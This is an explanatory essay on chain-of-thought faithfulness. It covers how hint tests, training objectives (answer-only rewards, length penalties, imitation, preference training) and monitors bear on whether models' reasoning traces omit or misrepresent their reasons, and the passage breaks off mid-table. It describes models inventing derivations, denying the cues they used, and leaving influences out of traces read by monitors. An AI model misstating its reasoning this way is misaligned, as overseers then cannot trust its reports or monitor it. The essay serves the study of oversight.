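# Why training leads language models to omit or misstate their reasons

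## Omission, misrepresentation and the stages of training

Many large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they give an answer. The technique began as a way to get better answers, since a model that first writes down the length of a triangle's third side can more easily find the perimeter. People soon started to read the trace as an explanation of the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 papers that use the technique and estimated that 21.7% of them contain a method or safety argument that depends on the trace being a true account of what the model computed. Among the 35 medical papers in the sample, the share was 40%.

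A reader who trusts a model's reasoning trace can be misled in two ways. Omission is leaving out a factor that influenced the answer, and misrepresentation is saying something false about how the model reached it, such as inventing a derivation. Developers shape what models write through several stages of training, and a training pressure that produces omission does not necessarily produce misrepresentation.

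### Why the trace can differ from the computation

To choose each token, a model passes all the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer updates long lists of numbers, called activations, and the last layer turns them into probabilities for the next token. Each new token joins the text the model processes at the next step, so a reasoning trace can carry intermediate results forward. But nothing in this procedure forces the sentences in the trace to describe what the activations did.

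Barez and colleagues argue that some mismatch between a model's trace and its computation comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes many things in parallel, while a trace is a single sequence of sentences and can follow at most one of the routes to an answer. They cite an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size with a separate calculation. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits, which omits the lookup and substitutes a different procedure. Barez and colleagues concede that much of the evidence about internal mechanisms comes from smaller models, so the extent of the mismatch in the largest ones is less certain.

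*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict the final answer at every point in the reasoning trace. A second model read the same unfinished trace and reported whether it had reached an answer yet. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could predict the answer long before the second model could find it in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, with a difference of 0.012, compared with 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI (0.227 compared with 0.435). The early part of a trace omits the fact that the answer was already available, and pages of apparent deliberation about a settled matter also come close to misrepresentation.

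A probe only shows that information is present, and the model may not be using it. To test whether it was, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a direction in the activations that predicted whether a model would call an external tool, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. They then pushed the activations along that direction. The decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often gave a rationale for the flipped decision in its reasoning trace.

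A reasoning trace can influence a model's answer even when it leaves out other things that influenced it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the traces of three models, telling them to leave out an item they otherwise almost always named, such as Einstein in a list of great scientists. The more extreme of two kinds of inserted reason reduced the item's appearance rate from above 99% to 26% for DeepSeek-R1 and to about 8% for two Qwen models.

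### One question, four traces

Suppose an experimenter asks a model which of these numbers is prime: (A) 87, (B) 91, (C) 97 or (D) 93. The model correctly picks C. The experimenter then repeats the question with an extra line, "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the model picks B. The extra line is a cue, a piece of information whose influence the experimenter can measure by removing it. Here the cue changed the answer, and the model could have produced any of the following reasoning traces before answering B.

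| Trace | Text before the answer B | Omission? | Misrepresentation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits the hint | "I can't easily decide between 91 and 97. The professor thinks it is B, so I'll go with B." | No | No |
| Silent | "The question asks for the one prime number in the list." | Yes | No |
| Silent, with an invented derivation | "87 and 93 divide by 3, and 97 divides by 7. That leaves 91, which has no factors." | Yes | Yes |
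| Denies using the hint | "A professor's opinion is quoted here, but I ignored it and checked each number myself." | No, the hint appears | Yes |

The trace with the invented derivation omits the professor and misrepresents how the model reached its answer, because the working it shows did not produce that answer. The working gives 7 as a factor of 97, when it is actually a factor of 91 (7 × 13).

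A trace with bad arithmetic is not necessarily a misrepresentation. If a model really did test 97, slipped, and settled on 91 for that reason, the same words would accurately record its mistake. If the professor had favoured C, every line of a derivation could be true and the trace would still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Readers often cannot tell these cases apart from the wording alone. Barez and colleagues describe a case where researchers looked inside the model. They gave Claude a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and the trace presented an intermediate value of 0.8 as though the model had calculated it. By analysing the activations, the researchers found that the model had worked backwards from the 4 to find a value that fitted.

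*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same line between fabrication, the production of false content, and omission, the failure to provide relevant true information, and applies both terms to models' explanations of their answers. It adds "pragmatic distortion" for statements that are true but misleading, which is close to the case of the derivation whose every line is correct. Tests of traces have often used a single standard instead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that on the strict definition a lie about the thought process and a trivial omission both make the whole trace unfaithful. One of its toy examples, a trace that attributes a number taken from a clue to divine inspiration, fails the strict test, as would a trace with no explanation at all.

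### The hint test

The usual way to look for these failures follows the example closely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets it out in four steps:

1. Put the question to the model without the cue, and record the answer.
2. Put the same question with a cue that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed and now matches the cue.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the cue in those cases.

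The acknowledgement rate is the share of kept cases whose trace acknowledges the cue. Young ran 498 questions through 12 models, asking each question once without a cue and once with each of six cues, for 41,832 runs in total. The answer moved to the option the cue favoured in 10,276 runs, and these are the kept cases.

At step 3, a model that is half guessing may choose B the second time by luck, in which case its trace has no influence to acknowledge. METR dealt with this by using mathematics problems without answer options and choosing only those the model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Step 3 also means that the rate is based on a different set of questions for each model. Young's cues changed between 20.2% and 44.6% of answers, depending on the model, and a model that follows the cue only on its hardest questions cannot be compared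 fairly with the others.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this style of test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the right option was always in the same position, and found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern without ever mentioning it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the trace instead of the prompt. They cut the trace short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and found that answers depended heavily on it for some tasks but hardly at all for others.

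Step 4 depends on how "acknowledge" is defined. A search for words such as "professor" accepts the trace that denies using the hint, because it contains the word. Young classified the same cases in two ways. One method accepted any trace that matched a list of key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of models. The other asked a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the trace depended on the hint. For hints that quoted a professor, the phrase-based method found acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases and the single judge in 53.9%. Much of that gap must come from traces that mention the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason, which would include denials.

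### What a low rate leaves open

The rate at which traces credit a hint doesn't measure whether the other traces merely omit the hint or also misrepresent the model's reasons. Suppose a hint changes 100 answers from each of two models, and each model credits the hint in 20 of its traces. In the other 80, one model just states the answer, while the other invents a derivation. Both score 20%, although the first has made 80 omissions and no misrepresentations, and the second has made 80 of each.

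Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use this point to dispute the conclusion that a trace is unfaithful if it omits the hint. Any readable explanation is compressed, they argue, so a missing hint may show only that the trace is incomplete. They also found that a trace can carry part of a hint's effect without ever mentioning the hint. In the prime-number example, the professor's opinion might make the model test 91 less carefully, and the careless test might then lead it to answer B. The trace would omit the hint, but the steps it did show would have helped produce the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the same possibilities, suggesting that a hint may cause visibly illogical reasoning or may act as a slight bias that accumulates mostly without being mentioned.

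Their other evidence is weaker than it looks. Zaman and Srivastava sampled many traces per question and counted how often at least one of them mentioned the hint. For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, and a hint from a professor, the figure approached 90% with 16 attempts. But if each trace independently mentioned the hint 13% of the time, 16 attempts would give 1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup>, or about 89%. At that rate, someone who read only one trace would usually find no mention of the hint. The result does show that the model can mention the hint, but repeated sampling made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or visual marks.

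In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) followed each answer by asking the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. Among the silent traces, this separates cases where the model then admits noticing the hint from cases where it denies it. Nearly all the replies were admissions (99.4%), which Mehta takes as evidence of deliberate omission. But the admissions don't establish that the model noticed the hint while answering, because the hint is still in the conversation and the model can find it when it processes the text again for the follow-up. Models also readily report hints when told to check for them, and did so in 68.2% of control questions that contained none.

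Hao and colleagues found a very different pattern when they asked a follow-up question about why an item was missing from a list that their planted reason had changed. DeepSeek-R1 gave the planted reason 5.1% of the time when it was extreme (hatred of humans, in the case of Einstein) and 35.3% of the time when it was milder. In place of the planted reason, the models offered explanations such as a wish to cover a diversity of fields. These are misrepresentations, but they appear in a later reply, and a model that invents reasons when questioned may have simply left the planted reason out of its earlier trace.

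In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents whose main claim conflicted with what the models had learned, and classified the reasoning traces behind the summaries. In a "silent override", the trace covers structure or style but never whether the claim is true. In a "rationalised override", the model argues in the trace that the source is misinformation and then declines to report the claim. GPT-4o's failures were mostly silent, while 65.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces were rationalised. Only a silent override is a clear omission, because a rationalised one includes a reason for departing from the source, though whether that is the real reason remains untested. A single count of unfaithful summaries would hide this difference between the two models.

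### The stages of training

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage suggests its own causes for the two failures.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it written by people who already knew their conclusion when they set out the argument for it. A model that predicts such text well will be good at producing plausible justifications, so pretraining is a possible cause of misrepresentation. There is some direct evidence that the problem can start at this stage. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with no planted cue. Some models answered yes to both or no to both and changed the supporting facts to fit, for instance by giving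 the same film two release dates. Llama 3.1 70B, which had only been through pretraining, did this systematically on 3.25% of pairs, and the later Llama 3.3 70B Instruct did so on 2.09%. These cases usually involve both omission and misrepresentation, because the model leaves a bias unmentioned and makes up a justification. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question may lead a model to recall different facts, but they think rationalisation is the more likely explanation.

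Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate reasoning written by people or by other models. That reasoning describes how the original writer reached the answer. The model may learn to write the same explanation while reaching the answer a different way, in which case the explanation misrepresents its reasons. If the examples never mention hints, the model may also learn to omit them.

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts problems with known solutions, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. When the reward depends only on the final answer, omitting a reason or inventing one doesn't lower it. How the rewards add up for a question like the one about primes depends on the details of the objective. A length penalty, which deducts reward for every token or for tokens beyond a limit, favours omitting the sentence about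 the professor. Some developers also reward the content of the trace directly. If they penalise mentioning hints but not using them, the model can earn the reward by using a hint and either leaving it out of the trace or writing a more respectable derivation.

Preference training makes a model more likely to give responses that score highly with human raters, or with a reward model trained to predict their ratings. Raters may well prefer a confident derivation to an admission such as "I went with the professor", in which case training would favour misrepresentation over disclosure. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues described two such pressures: an implicit penalty on length, and an incentive to disguise reasoning that the reward model would score low. They were considering whether a model might hide information in the phrasing of its reasoning trace, and they found no sign of this when they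 paraphrased their own model's traces.

The stages after pretraining have no fixed order. The instruction-following version of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions, went through imitation, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared the three versions, one from each stage, on addition problems. Reasoning traces from the last version led to more correct answers whichever version was given them, so the final stage had made the written reasoning more useful, though not necessarily more complete or true.

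Each stage of training starts from the model the previous stage produced, so a failure in the final model may come from any of them. Comparing the model before and after a stage helps identify the source, provided that the comparison counts each kind of failure separately. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with their DeepSeek-R1 counterparts, which had additional training in reasoning, and checked whether the reasoning trace reached its answer at the same point as the activations did. Overall agreement changed only modestly, but the kind of mismatch shifted.

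## What each training objective rewards

Whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to mention a hint in its reasoning trace depends on how the mention affects the reward. Much of this follows from the arithmetic of the training update, so we can predict the effect of each kind of training before looking at the results.

### When only the answer earns reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with a reward that did not depend on the content of its reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a program rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for enclosing its reasoning in a pair of tags. The model's accuracy on the 2024 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

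Write x for the question (including any hint), c for the trace and y for the answer. The model gives the trace a probability π(c | x), and then gives the answer a probability π(y | x, c). The reward R(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training tries to increase the average reward, J, by moving the model's parameters in this direction:

∇J = E[ R(y) × ( ∇ log π(c | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, c) ) ]

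Here E is the average over traces and answers that the model produces, and ∇ log π(c | x) is the change in the parameters that would most increase the probability of that trace. Rewarding a correct answer therefore makes everything before it more likely, including sentences that contributed nothing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the method's main problem as the use of a single final reward to supervise many tokens. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, contrast this final reward with step-level rewards, which score each reasoning step separately when it ends.

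Over many attempts, the luck averages out. Let V(c) be the probability that the model answers correctly once it has written the trace c. The part of the update that acts on the trace is then:

E[ V(c) × ∇ log π(c | x) ]

Suppose two traces are identical except that one includes the sentence "The professor thinks it is C, so I'll go with C." If the model is equally likely to answer correctly after either trace, V is the same and both traces get the same weight. The admission increases a trace's weight only if writing it makes a correct answer more likely, regardless of whether the admission is true. There is little reason to expect that for a one-line hint, because the model can read the hint in the prompt when it answers, without first copying it into the trace.

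When only the answer is rewarded, a model gains nothing by inventing a derivation unless it helps the model reach the right answer. An invented derivation can also do harm, because the model reads its own trace. If it writes that 97 is divisible by 7, it may then conclude that 97 isn't prime. The reward therefore discourages false working that leads to a wrong answer, but has no effect on false working that leads to the right one. It permits both omission and misrepresentation, but doesn't explain why a model would do either.

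### Habit and chance

If disclosing and silent traces earn the same reward, the reward alone doesn't determine how common each becomes. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a model which always answers correctly maximizes this objective however it divides its probability among the correct responses. They were studying why trained models lose variety in their solution methods, not disclosure, but their argument applies to any division of correct responses into groups, including those that mention a hint and those that don't.

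GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, samples a group of attempts at each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update pushes towards or away from that attempt. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question with a hint. Two are correct but don't mention the hint, one is correct and discloses it, and one is wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which gives each correct attempt an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. The update pushes towards silence about the hint twice and towards disclosure once, only because silence came up more often.

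Silence is then more likely next time, so it will probably come up more often again. For two kinds of correct response with probabilities π₁ and π₂, Lochab and colleagues show that each update is expected to change the logarithm of their ratio by

η × A⁺ × K × (π₁ − π₂)

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ the advantage of a correct response and K the number of attempts. Whenever π₁ is larger this is positive, so the gap keeps widening. In a toy model small enough for them to follow every probability, the correct response that started out commonest took over. When all the correct responses started out equal, an arbitrary one took over.

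A rare habit can disappear this way. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question. If 1% of a model's traces disclose the hint, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.99<sup>16</sup>, or about 15%. In the other 85% of groups, nothing directly reinforces disclosure. A language model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on other questions could still teach it to disclose the hint, an effect the toy model leaves out. The drift stops on any question where every attempt succeeds, because all the advantages are then zero.

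Many developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the one in training, which counteracts the drift. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π<sub>ref</sub> × exp(R/β), where π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model's probability. Two traces with equal reward have the same exponential factor, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. A model that disclosed in one trace out of five would continue to do so. In practice, the penalty may give little protection. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so each new reference included any drift up to that point. Lochab and colleagues leave the penalty out of their analysis.

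Clipping, another common device, may strengthen existing habits. It removes the incentive for an update to raise a token's probability beyond a set multiple of its earlier value. With a limit of 20%, the incentive ends at 60% for a token that starts at 50%, but at 1.2% for a token that starts at 1%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses a proposal that this asymmetry explains why some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when researchers rewarded them at random, but describes the findings on the subject as conflicting. The effect must also depend on the limit. DeepSeek allowed increases of up to elevenfold in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, the successor to R1-Zero, so clipping should have had much less influence there.

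This suggests that after training on answers alone, a model's traces should resemble those it wrote before. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found that trace quality before training correlated with trace quality after it on two measures, though neither measures disclosure (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*).

### Three traces with the same answer

Other rewards do differ between the traces. In a variant of the earlier question about which number is prime, the professor now favours the right answer, 97, and the model chooses it because of the hint. The lengths and rewards below are made up for illustration.

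| Trace | Tokens | Answer only | Minus 0.001 per token | Minus 0.5 for admitting the hint | Same grader, plus 0.3 for a worked derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses the hint | 120 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Silent | 100 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Silent, with an invented derivation | 180 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 1.3 |

With the length penalty, the silent trace scores highest because it avoids both the 20 tokens of the admission and the 80 tokens of the invented derivation. The penalty depends only on length, so it can also favour disclosure. The disclosing trace scores 0.06 higher than the derivation, so a model that used to choose between those two would become more open about its reasons.

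GRPO can magnify the 0.02 gap in reward between silence and disclosure because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group consists of just these three traces, the standard deviation is 0.034 and the advantages are 0.98 for silence, 0.39 for disclosure and −1.37 for the derivation, so the gap between silence and disclosure grows to 0.59. Adding one wrong answer of 100 tokens shrinks that gap to about 0.05. A length penalty should therefore have the most influence over traces on questions the model already gets right, where only length affects the differences in reward.

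Real length penalties vary. The simplest, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), always ranks a shorter correct response above a longer one. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) put a target length in the prompt and subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for each token the response was over or under the target. With a target of 180 tokens, the traces in the example would score 0.982, 0.976 and 1, and the invented derivation would score highest because it is exactly 180 tokens long. Their other version sets a maximum length and, like the simplest penalty, gives shorter correct responses a higher reward. So a result about length penalties may depend on whether the developer rewarded short traces or traces of a given length.

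The last two columns replace the length penalty with a grader that reads the trace. When the grader deducts 0.5 for admitting the hint, disclosure scores well below the other two traces, which tie at 1, so whether the model stays silent or invents a derivation depends on habit and chance. When the grader also adds 0.3 for a worked derivation, invention scores highest. A genuine derivation would earn the same 1.3, so this grader might encourage the model to solve the questions it can solve without the professor's hint. On questions it can't solve, copying the hint and inventing the working earns the highest reward available to it.

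The grader rewards invented working because it sees only text. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) argues that reward models can encourage misleading explanations because they cannot see how the model made its decision, so the model can fit its explanation to the reward. The paper proposes giving the reward model an estimate of which parts of the input caused the answer. In the example, the estimate would point to the professor's line, and the grader could withhold the 0.3.

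Developers sometimes reward the trace directly, for reasons unrelated to hints. R1-Zero's traces mixed English and Chinese, so when DeepSeek trained R1 it added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. Later it also used a safety model that scored the whole response, including the reasoning. DeepSeek applied the helpfulness model only to the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. The language reward creates no obvious incentive to hide a hint, but the safety model might if the trace would otherwise state a motive that the safety model has learned to score as unsafe.

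Even a reward model that reads only the answer can affect the trace. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that the same parameters usually produce both, so a style that training encourages in answers can spread to the reasoning. Training can also affect the trace through V, because the answer is more likely to admit relying on the professor once the trace has done so. If raters dislike that admission in the answer, traces that contain it lead to lower rewards on average, even though nobody scored the traces. Preference training on answers can thus favor traces that omit the admission, which a simple check for correctness does not do.

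### Copying recorded reasoning

Imitation works differently, because the traces come from somebody else. Training adjusts the model that does the copying, called the student, to reduce

−Σ<sub>t</sub> log π(c<sub>t</sub> | x, c<sub><t</sub>)

where c<sub>t</sub> is the next token of the recorded trace and c<sub><t</sub> is everything before it. The sum falls as the student gives the recorded tokens a higher probability. No term in it depends on how the student would reach the answer. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the student writes the trace itself, and V(c) measures how well that same student does after writing it.

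Imitation training has a definite effect on how often a model discloses its reasons, while rewarding only the answer does not. A model minimizes its imitation loss by matching the frequencies in the recorded traces. If one in five traces includes an acknowledgment of the hint, a perfectly trained student will acknowledge it one time in five. Tidy worked solutions seldom include anything except the working, so a student trained on them will seldom mention other influences on its answer.

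Imitation can also teach a model to misrepresent its reasoning when every recorded trace is honest. A person checking whether 97 is prime might divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and write down the results. A model trained on this trace may already know the answer from seeing 97 in many lists of primes, but it still learns to write out the divisions, which are correct but did not produce its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a similar possible explanation for Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59. Claude may have learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, while it had to learn to do the arithmetic directly.

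A student can also copy an admission regardless of whether it is true. If its training data often contains "I'll go with the professor", it may write that sentence on questions where the professor made no difference. A hint test that looks only at changed answers would miss these false admissions, because they occur where the hint had no effect.

Imitation training does encourage a student model to rely on the reasoning steps it copies. The training data usually includes the answer that follows those steps, and the easiest way to predict the answer may be to infer it from them. When the student can't solve a problem any other way, the copied steps can become its real method. The student is more likely to misrepresent its reasoning when it already has a shortcut to the answer.

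### The trace as a private workspace

OpenAI takes a more hopeful view of training on answers alone in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), arguing that it keeps the trace private, so the model can think anything there without punishment. Training also favors the traces that do most to produce a high-scoring answer, so they should fill with thinking that the model uses. By contrast, when an ordinary chatbot is told to "think step by step", its reasoning is part of the reply and has to look helpful and harmless like the rest. Korbak and colleagues compare a reasoning model's trace to its activations because training shapes both only through their contribution to the answer. Both may contain things that would lose reward if they appeared in the final answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

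Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove a version of the claim for a very simple transformer. The model gets a starting point and a jumbled list of links that make up two separate chains, and has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always do this in one step. The reward depends only on the last point the model names, so more than one method can earn it, including a meandering walk that mostly goes backwards. Training still leads the model to follow the chain one link at a time if enough examples start near the end. Without these easier examples, learning becomes infeasible.

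Rewarding answers can therefore produce a readable record of the steps that led to them. But the proof assumes a model that can write only points on the chains, so the record is easy to read from the start and the model has no way to state a false reason. Training also settled on the efficient method, which includes only the steps the answer needs. Such training would often remove a sentence crediting a hint.

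The private-workspace argument is better at ruling out misrepresentation than omission. If training doesn't reward how the reasoning looks to a reader, the model has little incentive to invent a respectable derivation, which takes extra work and could lead to a wrong answer. The model also has no incentive to hide a hint, but it may still leave the hint out, because a hint can influence the answer without being written down. OpenAI lists three ways in which reinforcement learning might still make traces less informative: limits on length, indirect pressure from rewards on the answer, and random drift from noise in the updates, which would happen without any incentive.

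### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might write down a reasoning step. Necessity means that the model can't do the task without writing the step. Propensity means that the model tends to write the step even though it doesn't need to.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and it can carry a result from the last layers back to the first only by writing a token and reading it in again. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can hold therefore has to pass through the trace. A reader might still not understand the trace, since a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because pretraining leaves them with a strong tendency to use language as people do.

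A penalty on a reasoning step is more likely to remove the step if the model doesn't need it. Suppose a grader awards 1 for a correct answer and deducts 0.5 for a certain step, and leaving the step out reduces the chance of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.3. Writing the step earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, and leaving it out earns 0.3, so the step stays. If leaving it out made no difference to the answer, even a deduction of 0.01 would favour dropping it. Training that penalises what the trace contains should therefore first reduce the model's propensity to write out reasoning it doesn't need to write. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the same guess in its post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It guesses that such training mostly changes a model's tendency to reason in the open when it doesn't need to, and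 does less to make it better at reasoning out of sight. If the penalty is large enough, a model might also keep a necessary step but disguise it.

Following a one-line hint is a clear case of propensity. It would be convenient if hard problems were safe from omission, on the grounds that the model needs the trace to solve them. But a model may need the trace for one part of a problem while something else influences the answer without appearing in it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, replace the simple division into necessary and unnecessary traces with four levels, which they illustrate with a medical diagnosis:

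- At level 0, the model may not need the trace at all, and could have reached the diagnosis before writing anything.
- At level 1, it needs the trace to reach the diagnosis, perhaps to convert laboratory values, but the patient's age can affect the answer separately.
- At level 2, age can't act separately from the trace, though it may do no more than slightly bias many steps about other things.
- At level 3, the model has to spend a run of consecutive steps mainly on the patient's age.

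They tested this on thyroid cases with ten possible diagnoses. For each case they removed one fact from the prompt, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model reached the right diagnosis with and without it. They sampled at least a thousand traces for each version of the prompt. If a model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct responses, since (50 − 40)/50 = 0.2. They counted a trace as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without one.

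For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct responses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never used either fact in their reasoning. A diagnosis reached in advance can't explain these omissions, because the model could not reach the diagnosis without the trace. When Bürger and colleagues added each fact at the point where the model had settled on its answer, leaving the earlier trace unchanged, sex had only 7% of its full effect and the thyroxine entry had 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the written reasoning without appearing in it, which is level 2.

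The largest model in the study had 31 billion parameters, and the method can't show which individual traces were affected. Still, the result narrows the cases in which we can rely on a model to write out an influence because it needs to. Bürger and colleagues expect influences to become visible at level 3, when the run of steps is long enough, but they have not tested this. The facts they studied were ordinary, and nobody had trained the model to hide them, so omission on this scale can occur without a penalty on disclosure.

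### What each pressure predicts

The predictions below are about answers that a hint or some other factor influenced, except where a trace credits a factor that had no effect. They don't cover changes in how often the model follows hints. A model that stops following hints will also mention them less, without becoming less open about its reasons.

| Training pressure | Omission | Misrepresentation | Result that would count against the prediction |
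|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | Permitted. The rate stays near the earlier habit or drifts towards whatever was already commoner | Permitted if the answer stays right, discouraged if false working spoils it | Disclosure moves the same way in models that started with opposite habits |
| Penalty for each token | Rises, mainly on questions the model already answers correctly | Falls, because invented working costs tokens | Traces get much shorter but disclose as often as before |
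| Imitation of written reasoning | Follows the rate in the recorded traces | Rises where the student has its own route to the answer | Changing how often the recorded traces disclose has no effect on the student |
| Preference training on the answer | Rises if raters dislike admissions | Rises if raters like derivations they can't check | Raters' tastes change the answers but leave the traces as they were |
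| Direct penalty for admitting a hint | Rises, except where the model has to write the step | No push from the penalty alone, but a rise if the grader also rewards worked derivations | The model keeps using the hint and keeps admitting it |
| Direct reward for disclosure | Falls | False admissions rise if the grader can't tell whether the hint mattered | Admissions rise only where the hint changed the answer, although the grader could not check |

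## Experiments that reward only the answer

Researchers can test whether rewarding answers alone teaches a model to leave hints out of its reasoning by saving copies of the model at intervals during training and giving every copy the same hint test. Disclosure should fall as training goes on if the reward teaches omission, but stay near where it started if the reward only leaves an old habit uncorrected. In the second case, it may still drift towards whatever the model already did most often, as the gradient argument predicts. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) ran this kind of test on two small models in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. Their measure of disclosure mostly rose over the first few hundred steps and then levelled off, which is hard to reconcile with a reward that teaches omission.

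### A score for what a reader can detect

Xiong and colleagues used a measure from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. A second model, the monitor, reads a trace and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. The monitor's true positive rate is the share of influenced answers that it flags, and its true negative rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it leaves unflagged. The product of the two rates is called g-mean² (the square of their geometric mean). A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half the answers at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Unlike more familiar classifier scores such as accuracy, g-mean² doesn't shift when the behaviour becomes rarer or more common, which matters when training changes how often a model follows hints.

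A model that picks the hinted answer might have picked it without the hint. Guan and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest share of these answers that the hint could have caused, much as Bürger and colleagues did for the thyroid cases. Suppose a model picks B in 20% of runs without the hint and in 80% of runs with it. The hint must account for at least (80 − 20)/80 = 75% of the B answers in the hinted runs. If the monitor flags 45% of those answers, its true positive rate is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. Suppose it also wrongly flags 19% of the hinted runs in which the model chose another answer, but none of the runs without a hint. The true negative rate is then √(1 × 0.81) = 0.9, and g-mean² is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

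Because the 75% is a minimum, the score can be too high. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model guesses among four options when it has no hint. When it has one, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the hinted option in 85% of runs. The minimum share of those answers attributed to the hint is (85 − 25)/85, or 71%, but the hint caused 94% of them. A monitor could therefore get a perfect true positive rate even if a quarter of the influenced traces never mentioned the hint.

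Xiong and colleagues used a version that instructs the monitor to require an explicit mention of the hint in the trace. The score therefore measures omission but, like the acknowledgement rate, does not measure misrepresentation.

### Two small models, subject by subject

Both models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had already learned to write long reasoning traces by imitation. During reinforcement learning, a program rewarded correct answers and gave a small bonus for putting the reasoning inside the right tags. Each run lasted 800 steps and used mathematics, coding, science or instruction-following tasks, or a mixture of these. For instruction-following tasks, the program checked whether the answer satisfied the constraints in the prompt.

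Xiong and colleagues then tested saved copies of each model with hints that pointed to wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, the hint was a professor's opinion, leaked grading code, or an answer that the prompt said came from unauthorised access. The table gives the average change in g-mean² for the two models on science, coding and general questions.

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
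|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Coding | 0.11 | 0.04 |
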